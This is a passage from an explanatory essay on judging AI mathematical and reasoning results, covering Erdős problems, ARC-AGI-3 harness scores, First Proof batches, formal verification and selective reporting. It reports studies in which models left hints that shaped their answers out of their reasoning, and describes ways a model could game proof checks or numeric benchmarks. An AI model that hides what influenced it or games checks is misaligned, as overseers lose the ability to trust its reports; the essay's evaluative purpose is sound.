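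Level A also doesn't cover how people selected the result. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 candidate solutions, and mathematicians could clearly mark 200 as right or wrong. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős didn't mean to ask. Only 13 were correct in the intended sense, and most of those were already in the literature. The successful solutions can fairly count as autonomous, because people did little more than correct minor inaccuracies, but people still had to find them among the failures.

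Two runs on First Proof show a smaller effect of the same kind. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on the ten unaltered problem statements with two versions of Gemini. According to most of the experts consulted, one run got four problems right and the other got five. Taking the better answer to each problem gives six, but a user could reach six only by knowing which answers were right.

A card should also record the harness. Feng and colleagues gave the prompts from Aletheia's 13 successful Erdős solutions to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model as Aletheia and about twice as much computing power per problem. Deep Think solved eight of the problems. The comparison favors Aletheia because they chose the problems from its successes, but it shows that the same prompt can be enough for one system and not for another.

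### Hints that a transcript leaves out

Publishing every prompt shows readers which hints a model received, but not which ones it used. The model's written reasoning may not show this either. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen inserted six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer, into multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the model mentioned it in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

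Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. There were 41,832 runs, or seven per model and question, which is consistent with one run without a hint and one with each kind of hint. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs that contained one. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

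Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others, averaging 53.9% for a user's suggestion and 35.5% for hints based on consistency. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The low rate for helpful hints is particularly relevant to a claim of independent discovery, where the concern is that a hint helped.

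These percentages are less exact than they look. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that some of the methods agreed little better than chance when the hint was a user's suggestion. Some answers may also have changed through ordinary variation between runs rather than because of the hint, in which case an explanation that doesn't mention the hint leaves out nothing that affected the answer.

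The final answer is an even worse guide. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Final answers are usually much shorter and leave out many other things too, so the gap doesn't have to mean, as Young concludes, that models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. Either way, a reader who sees only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgments.

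Feng and colleagues classified four of Aletheia's Erdős solutions as independent rediscoveries, partly by reading its reasoning to check that it hadn't copied them from the literature. They acknowledged that it might have absorbed the solutions indirectly during training. If a model can leave out a hint that is in its prompt, then not mentioning a source in its reasoning is weak evidence that the source had no influence.

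Removing the hint is a better test of its effect than reading the transcripts. Suppose a model solves a problem in 12 of 20 runs when the prompt names a method, and in 11 of 20 when it doesn't. The hint probably made little difference, whatever the transcripts contain. If the model solves it in only 1 of 20 runs without the hint, the hint clearly mattered, even if the model's output never mentions it.

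### What success and failure show

Solving a hard problem without hints is good evidence that the model and its harness can find such an answer independently. It is much stronger evidence than a correct answer to a multiple-choice question, because almost nobody could guess a long proof or an explicit counterexample. Epoch AI cautioned in advance that most of the solution might come from an obscure earlier result, or that the model might propose a search that a supercomputer then carries out with little mathematical insight. Either success would be weaker evidence of mathematical ability, even though the model needed no hint.

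Success with a hint doesn't show that the model needed it. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra might also have proved the cycle double cover conjecture from a one-line prompt.

Failure without hints is weaker evidence than success. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can solve a problem, where "can" means succeeding in a quarter of runs. If the model can't solve it, every run fails. One success would show that the model can solve it, but after four failures the evaluator should still think there is a 24% chance that it can. It would take 11 failures to bring this below 5%. If "can" meant succeeding in one run in a hundred, 11 failures would hardly change the evaluator's estimate.

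A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to its mathematical ability. When Epoch AI first tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on its open problems, the models sometimes recognized that a problem was unsolved and gave up. Aletheia tended to choose the easiest interpretation of an ambiguous question, even when an expert would have known it wasn't the intended one. Demanding effort might fix the first failure, and stating the task more clearly might fix the second, without giving away any of the solution.

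An evaluator can learn more from a failure by adding hints one at a time, starting with the smallest, and running each version several times in new conversations. If the model succeeds when told only that a solution exists, it could already find a method and carry it out. If it succeeds only after being told the method, it can use the method but hasn't shown that it can choose it. If it still fails after many runs even when given most of the proof, that is much stronger evidence that the problem is beyond that model and harness.

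## Results in unfamiliar domains

Adding hints one at a time can show what a model is able to do on one problem. Whether it will manage other problems as well depends partly on how closely the first one resembled its training. A problem can be unfamiliar in four ways:

- A new instance is an unpublished example of a known type. Probably nobody has ever printed the product of 48,317 and 90,266, but a model that can do long multiplication needs nothing new to find it.
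- A new subject has content the model has never met, such as the rules of a card game that a family invented last week.
- A new form presents familiar content in an unusual way, such as a sum in base 9 or a picture supplied as a grid of numbers.
- A new method is an approach that the model hasn't seen anyone apply to such problems. The model needs one when the usual approaches fail.

A problem can be unfamiliar in one of these ways and ordinary in the others. A question about the invented card game may need only simple counting, while a question about whole numbers may need a method that nobody has found yet. Test makers can ensure that an instance is new by writing the question themselves and keeping it private. This keeps the exact question and answer out of the training data, but a model may still have seen thousands of similar problems.

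### Why outsiders can't measure the distance

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot measure how far a problem lies from it. They can search the web for the question, but they will miss private data that the developer bought and practice problems that it generated. The probabilities a model assigns to a text partly indicate how familiar the wording is, as in Haller and colleagues' experiment with altered statements. They are a poor guide to whether the problem is familiar, because a problem unlike any in the training data can be written in ordinary language.

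A model can become familiar with a test even when the test is private. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model has to work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The ARC Prize Foundation makes these tests and keeps the scoring puzzles secret. But a developer could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, discard the wrong solutions, train on the rest, and repeat this millions of times. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation argues that something like this has happened, on purpose or by accident.

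In a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, numbers stood for colors. The prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the color code, but the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. This strongly suggests that the training data contained ARC material. It doesn't show that Google trained the model on invented puzzles, because ARC's public puzzles use the same color code.

Contamination is also a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, adopt Terence Tao's description of a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it combines published techniques in ways that can amount to real research. They note that a given solution can be hard to place on this spectrum.

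### Altered versions of familiar tasks

One way around the problem is to alter a task that the model certainly knows. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on pairs of tasks, such as arithmetic in base 10 and base 9, or ordinary chess and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but much worse than on the originals. *Embers of Autoregression*, from the same year, found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. In 2024, *GSM-Symbolic* found that changing the numbers in school mathematics problems lowered models' scores, and that adding irrelevant remarks lowered them by up to 65%.

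These results suggest that the models had learned something general but relied heavily on common cases. They don't show exactly how heavily, because some of the alterations also make a task harder for people, such as switching addition to base 9, which would slow most adults down.

The models tested are also long out of date. A 2024 follow-up to *Embers of Autoregression* found that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, though it was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text. These altered tasks have become less useful as tests of unfamiliarity, because developers can generate unlimited base-9 sums for training, and a model that can run programs can do such a sum with a line of code.

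### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, goes further by making nearly everything about the task new. It consists of 135 small games designed for the test. On each turn, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and responds with one of five keys, an undo or a click on a cell. The games use basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, but no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and explains how to submit an action, but not what the actions do or what counts as winning. The model has to find that out by trying things.

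The designers used a rough test of novelty. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This test compares the games with one another, but nobody outside the labs can compare them with a model's training data this way.

The 25 public games serve as a demonstration. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

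A model can finish every game and still get a low score, because the score depends on how many actions it takes. If the human baseline for level *l* is *h_l* actions and the model takes *a_l*, the scores for the level and the whole game are

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_l l\,S_l}{\sum_l l}$$

where *S_l* is zero if the model doesn't finish the level. Suppose a model finishes the first three of five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline. Each finished level scores 25%, so the game scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%. ARC Prize also limits the extra credit for beating the baseline, so that no game can score more than 100%.

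The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them solved completely. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all.

When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private set, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the human median, and a model that finishes a level just before that point scores about 4% for that level. A model that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, at the slowest permitted pace, would score about 0.27%, so the best models can't have done much more than finish some of the early levels.

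ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks at why the next two models did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. AI agents compared 160 recorded attempts with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. The models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it. They also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted actions testing that theory.

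Success on one level could also give the false impression that a model understood the game. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and it never recovered from its mistake.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores

By July 2026, the best verified score on the semi-private set was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. According to ARC Prize, neither harness supplies rules or strategies for the games.

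| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. It also made the choice of setting almost irrelevant, and it cut the cost of the test at maximum effort from about $26,000 to $17,000. This suggests that Astra's main difficulty in the Standard harness was retaining what it had already worked out.

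Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with the higher score. But a harness that only preserves and condenses a model's reasoning can't solve a game by itself. The Provider Adapter score is arguably the fairer comparison with humans, because people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because they all work under the same conditions.

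It is less clear how unfamiliar the games still were by September. ARC Prize had released three games in a preview in July 2025 and the full public set in March 2026, and its analysis of GPT-5.5 mentions more than a million recorded plays. A developer could have trained on this material or on imitations of it. ARC Prize wants its official results to exclude specially prepared systems, but it reports no check of Astra's training data. Astra probably had not seen the rules of the private games, but it may have trained on games of the same form. The result is therefore strong evidence that Astra can work out new rules in a grid game and weaker evidence that it could handle a form of task it had never seen.

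*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the Provider Adapter in December. Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. It had won the 2025 preview with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions would change the picture. Competition entries can be built specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores partly measure the skill of the people who designed them.

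### Harnesses on public and private games

ARC Prize had already seen that a harness can help unevenly. A team at Duke University built one that let a model search the record of its past actions with Python programs instead of rereading thousands of cells. With this harness, the model solved all three of the public games the team worked with, in about as many actions as people needed. ARC Prize then tried the harness on the rest of the public set, which the team hadn't seen. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but the score on another game, BP35, was 0% with or without it.

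These two scores show that the same harness can greatly improve a model's results on one new game and make no difference on another. They don't quite support ARC Prize's conclusion that good results on games a harness's designers have seen don't carry over to unseen ones, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The jump on TR87 also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and use the controls, so its original 0% on that game didn't mean the task was beyond the model.

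Several later harnesses scored close to 100%, but most of these scores come from the public games.

| Model | Harness | Score | Games | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema | 98.98% | Public | Schema's developers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | 95.35% | Public | Schema's developers |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands | 99.95% | 25 games, probably the public set | Strands Agents |

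*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. If a game scored below 80, the developers reran it with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the higher score. This rule favors the harness, but it can't explain most of the gain, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the same public games without Schema.

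Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a more general harness, with tools for searching files and running programs. The company contrasts its result with Claude Opus 5's score of 30.16% without the harness. If the lower score comes from the harder semi-private games, as official scores do, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the harness. The company also mentions that NVIDIA scored 100% with the same model and its own harness.

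High scores on the public games show that a good harness can greatly improve a model's performance. They are poor evidence about unfamiliar games, because anyone can study the public ones. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Of the high scores in the table, only Astra's comes from games that the harness's designers couldn't have examined in advance.

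### First Proof's second batch

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests models on questions whose answers mathematicians have found in their own research but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's first formally graded test.

Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages. Before choosing them, the organizers let GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, among other models, try the candidates for up to 30 minutes, using a service that kept no data. They dropped one candidate because it followed immediately from a published result and another because a model found a paper that nearly answered it. None of these models solved any of the final ten. The test therefore excluded problems that a model could solve quickly, and its pass rate may underestimate how often models succeed on ordinary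 research questions.

The organizers ran four systems once each, with 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. The 30 referees didn't know which system had written which proof. Each submission went to at least two referees, and the editors then rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The top two ratings counted as a pass.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
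|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven problems received at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this isn't a 70% score for any one system. The UCLA harness solved the same five problems as the plain model, at about 40 times the cost. ProofCouncil solved two others but failed one that the plain model solved, because errors in OpenAI's service left it without an answer. Momus also had technical faults, so its result may understate its ability.

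ChatGPT's prompt asked for a rigorous proof and told the model to work very hard, but gave no mathematical guidance. Some of the problems did state the conclusion to be proved. Problem 2, for example, asked for a proof that a certain limit equals √3. Problem 1 only asked whether a certain structure exists, and Momus tried to prove that it doesn't, although it does.

### Closeness to published work

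Abouzaid and colleagues observe that the systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Problem 2 is the clearest example. Richard Schwartz had recently solved an old conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be, and for First Proof he restated it in terms of maps that stretch and shrink triangles. He estimated that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and two of them kept his labels B, T, D and H without citing his paper.

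The systems had to translate the argument to a new instance, which takes some skill. But a reader who knew only that the problem was unpublished and that the original conjecture had stood for almost 50 years would have greatly overestimated how much the systems discovered themselves.

Problem 4, by Larry Guth, needed a new way to tell apart two similar-looking questions about maps between four-dimensional boxes. None of the systems came close to a proof. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, who suggested that the unsolved problems were further from the literature in subject or ideas, and not necessarily harder.

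The time people needed supports the second part of her explanation. Guth spent a third of his working time on his result for about two weeks. Problem 6 took two mathematicians four or five months of serious effort, and the two systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro that produced an answer both solved it flawlessly.

The first part fits the results less well. Problem 10 asked for a version, for von Neumann algebras, of an argument already known for groups. Like Problem 2, it required translating an existing proof, but the translation was much more delicate, and no system passed. Problem 7 concerned a complex of shapes whose definition appears to be completely new, yet all four systems found a counterexample, as its authors had done within a few hours. Ordinary methods were enough for Problem 7 despite its new subject, while the systems couldn't adapt the known proof for Problem 10. Nobody had ranked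 the problems by their distance from the literature before the test, so it is also easy to see the unsolved ones as more distant afterwards.

The systems could do more than copy. On Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, the contributors had judged several classical methods unusable because one term was too irregular. ProofCouncil found an estimate that made a classical approach work, and it proved a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had. The referees rated its solution essentially flawless. Applying these ideas to this problem was new, although the model had probably encountered all of them in training.

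In many of the failures, the systems wrote out the routine steps in great detail but hurried past the hardest one, often by calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, which contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, it treated a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. The editors noted that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. In an unfamiliar domain, a polished argument may therefore be least reliable at its hardest step, where the reader most needs help.

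### The first and third batches

The first batch, in February 2026, was much less controlled. The organizers let anyone work on the ten problems for a week, without checking how much human help the models received or formally grading the answers. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company used a model that was still in training, asked it to clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and sometimes had people choose the best of several attempts. OpenAI thought that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. It had also believed its proof of Problem 2 was correct, but changed its assessment after the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

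Five correct proofs would still be impressive, but they can't be compared directly with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five in the second batch, because that model had one attempt and no help.

The third batch, in October 2026, used ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. The negative scores were meant to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one (First Proof, 2026).

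First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct solutions.

| System | Main models | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
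| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, both well below the costs in the second batch. MerLean solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, although it used the same model. A harness can make results worse, but with one run on ten problems, part of the difference could be chance.

Siege answered five of the ten problems and got three right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right. Siege avoided some wrong answers by leaving problems unanswered, but the answers it did submit were no more reliable than Astra's. The numbers are too small to show whether Siege could identify the problems it couldn't solve.

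The three batches are weak evidence of a trend. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model both improved between the second and third, probably mainly because of newer models. But the problems and the scoring changed too, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches. Ten problems also leave a wide margin of error. If they were a random sample from a large pool, seven correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

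### What the tests imply for another domain

That margin applies only to problems of the same kind. Suppose an engineer wants a model to diagnose faults in a machine that exists in only one factory and has never been documented or discussed online. The machine is a new subject, its sensor readings may come in a new form, and some faults may need a new method.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is encouraging if the model can adjust a machine's controls freely, see the effects immediately and recognize when it has succeeded. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. If the same setting gives different results on different days, or a wrong setting breaks the machine, the model can't learn the machine's rules the way it learned the games.

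First Proof is more relevant if the engineer can write down everything that matters and careful reasoning from it leads to the diagnosis. The third batch suggests that a current model would have a good chance, particularly if the engineering literature covers similar machines. But every First Proof problem already had a fairly short human solution, and nobody knows in advance whether the fault has one. Success rates can be much lower without that assurance. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

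Broad benchmark scores don't settle the matter either. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, yet neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on samples of its own work, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Poor results are just as risky to generalize. Language models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but within six months Astra showed that they can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. Opus 4.6 had already gone from complete failure to near-perfect play on TR87 with a different harness. If a model fails to diagnose the engineer's machine, it may be forgetting earlier readings, which a better harness could fix without changing the model or giving it any hint about the fault.

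The engineer can learn more by copying First Proof's design than by relying on its scores. The factory's records probably include faults that its staff have already diagnosed but never written about publicly. The engineer could give the model the readings from 20 of these, in the harness the factory would use, and have colleagues grade the answers without knowing who or what produced them. It would help to sort the faults beforehand into those that resemble common problems in other machines and those that don't. If the model diagnoses nine of the ten ordinary faults and two of the ten unusual ones, the overall score of 55% would probably overstate its chance of diagnosing the next unusual fault.

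## How to judge a single result

Suppose the engineer has run that test and now gives the model a new fault, which it diagnoses as a worn bearing. Opening the machine will show whether the bearing is worn, but much less about whether to trust the model's next diagnosis, because even a model that gets only a fifth of unusual faults right will sometimes be correct.

Whether an answer is correct is a separate question from whether its source is reliable. Prompt sensitivity, hints and prompt engineering mostly concern the source's reliability. They matter when judging a single answer only if nobody can check that answer well, because the source's record is then most of the evidence.

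### What a formal proof settles

In mathematics, a formal proof can settle whether a result is correct. If Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, the theorem is true, regardless of how much prompt engineering the model needed, whether an expert told it which method to use, or how many earlier attempts failed.

Most of the remaining risk is that the statement is the wrong one. Adamczewski and Bloom give the example of problem 741 in the online collection of Paul Erdős's problems. Part of it concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, and "density" has several definitions. An AI agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. Both proofs are correct, but whether they answer Erdős's question depends on which definition he meant.

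Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to make this comparison. *Formal Conjectures*, a library of open problems stated in Lean, relies on careful human review, with plans to use AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, to help find faulty statements. A badly stated conjecture is often trivially true or false, so an unexpectedly easy proof is a warning sign.

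A model could also get a worthless proof accepted if the check is set up carelessly. It might prove a slightly different theorem, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an assumption. Comparator, a checking program from the organization that develops Lean, guards against all three. It requires the statement and its definitions to be identical to a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof from scratch. Epoch AI concedes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has bugs, but expects them to let a false proof through extremely rarely.

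The lack of a formal proof is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because a correct proof can be hard to formalize. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the formal version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument used a deep result that was missing from Lean's library and had to be proved from first principles.

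Tao (2026) raises a different objection in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*: a proof no human can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. This is a sensible standard for mathematical proofs, but failing to meet it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem.

### How much a weaker check is worth

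Most answers never get a formal proof. A colleague, a test program or another model checks them instead, and some wrong answers get through. Let *r* be the share of proposed answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that pass the check, and *f* the share of wrong answers that pass. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}$$

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right, and a check passes 95% of the right ones, or 285. If the check also passes 20% of the 700 wrong answers, or 140, then 67% of the 425 answers that pass are right. If it passes only 1% of the wrong answers, or seven, then 98% of the answers that pass are right.

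Passing more of the right answers hardly makes a passed answer more reliable. If the check passed all 300 right answers and still passed 20% of the wrong ones, a passed answer would be right 68% of the time. Rejecting more of the wrong answers would improve reliability more.

The result also depends on how often the model was right to begin with.

| Proposed answers that are right | Passed answers that are right, if the check passes 20% of wrong ones | The same, if it passes 1% of wrong ones |
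|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 99% |
| 30% | 67% | 98% |
| 2% | 9% | 66% |

A check that works well on familiar problems can be inadequate in an unfamiliar domain, even if it is just as good at spotting mistakes there. Aletheia's own checker was a weak filter for its solutions to Erdős problems. Of the accepted solutions that mathematicians could clearly grade, fewer than a third were even technically correct.

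Automatic checks short of a formal proof also have weaknesses. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss HorizonMath, a benchmark of open problems. Some of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number, and the benchmark accepts a formula that matches the number to high precision. A model could pass by writing the digits into its answer, so HorizonMath has another model look for such tricks. Even without them, a match is strong evidence that the formula is correct, but not proof.

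Checks can also miss correct answers. In July 2026, Epoch AI dropped two problems from an earlier benchmark because its checking programs couldn't recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

Tao argues that generative AI is especially likely to do well on a test without having the quality the test is meant to detect, because it optimizes for output that looks satisfactory. If that is right, a check may catch fewer mistakes in AI answers than its record with human mistakes suggests. A referee who catches 80% of students' errors might catch a smaller share of a model's, because the model's errors come in fluent prose and follow the usual form of a good answer.

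### One success among many attempts

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. This probability is pass@k with *k* = 100, and it is the right measure if someone can recognize a success and discard the failures. For an agent that moves money or changes a patient's prescription, the right measure is the chance that all 100 attempts succeed, which is practically zero here.

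If a company publishes only the run that worked, readers can't tell whether the model succeeds 2% of the time or 98%. If the result is a formal proof, not knowing the success rate affects only their view of the model, since they can check the proof itself.

With a weaker check, the number of discarded attempts also affects how likely the published answer is to be right. Suppose a model answers a problem wrongly every time. If the check passes 1% of wrong answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will pass. If the check passes 20%, five attempts make a false success more likely than not. A reader who sees that an answer passed therefore also needs to know how many others were checked.

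People can also choose which problems to report. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000 and published Lean versions of the results, but did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. On a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%.

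Even if the rumor were true, the ten theorems would be just as well proved, but the 2% success rate could have two different explanations. The model might have had a 2% chance of solving each of the 500 problems, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve about 430 of them. Or it might have been able to solve ten of them every time and the rest never, in which case more attempts would solve no others. Only repeated runs on the same problems can show which explanation is closer to the truth.

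### When several runs agree

Two runs that give the same answer are better evidence than one if their mistakes would usually differ. Suppose each run is right 30% of the time, and a wrong run is equally likely to give any of 100 wrong answers. Both runs will give the right answer in 9% of cases and the same wrong answer in 0.49%, so when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time.

Now suppose every wrong run gives the same wrong answer. Both runs are still right in 9% of cases, but they agree on the wrong answer in 49%. When they agree, their answer is right only 16% of the time, which is worse than the 30% for a single run.

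Real runs fall between these extremes, because runs of one model share the same training and therefore many of the same errors. On the car-wash question, Sonar gave the same wrong answer ten times in a row, which could easily have persuaded someone who didn't know the right one.

Taking a majority vote has the same limit, because it strengthens whichever answer the model already favors. On a question with two possible answers, if each run is independently right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 runs is right 75% of the time. If each run is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

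The gains and losses from voting can nearly cancel over a whole test. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model is right in 90% of runs on each of 70 questions and in 20% of runs on each of the other 30. A single run scores 69% on average. A vote over a very large number of runs gets the 70 right and the 30 wrong, so it scores 70%.

Rewording a prompt can expose errors that rerunning it would miss. If a model gives the wrong date for a bridge only when the question uses a certain rare word, ten more runs of the same prompt would repeat the mistake, but ten paraphrases without that word would expose it. If the model has learned the wrong date, it will probably give that date in response to all ten paraphrases. A second model from another company may help, though both have probably learned from much of the same text.

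Agreement between different methods is often more useful than agreement between repeats of the same method. When GPT-6 Astra solved some Erdős problems more than once, Adamczewski and Bloom compared the solutions. After a first look, they judged that six solutions to one problem contained three distinct arguments, four solutions to another also contained three, and two solutions to a third were essentially the same. Lean had checked all of these solutions, so the agreement wasn't needed as evidence. In a field without formal proofs, three different arguments would be stronger evidence than six copies of one, because a single bad step could invalidate all six copies.

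Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret than agreement. If five runs give three different values for a quantity that has only one, at least two of those values must be wrong, and the user can tell this without an expert or a checking program.

### Tao's list

Few announcements about AI and mathematics provide enough information to apply these tests. In an August 2026 essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that most of the evidence had not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his criticisms into four weaknesses and add a fifth:

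- Companies and users announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
- They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they paid for.
- It is unclear how much human mathematicians guided the model.
- It is unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature, and so perhaps in the training data.
- Different models rarely try the same problems under the same conditions.

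Tao also mentions non-scientific incentives and a tendency to confuse whether AI can do something with whether it should. These criticisms concern the inference from "a model proved this" to "models can now prove things like this", not the correctness of any particular proof.

### FrontierMath Erdős

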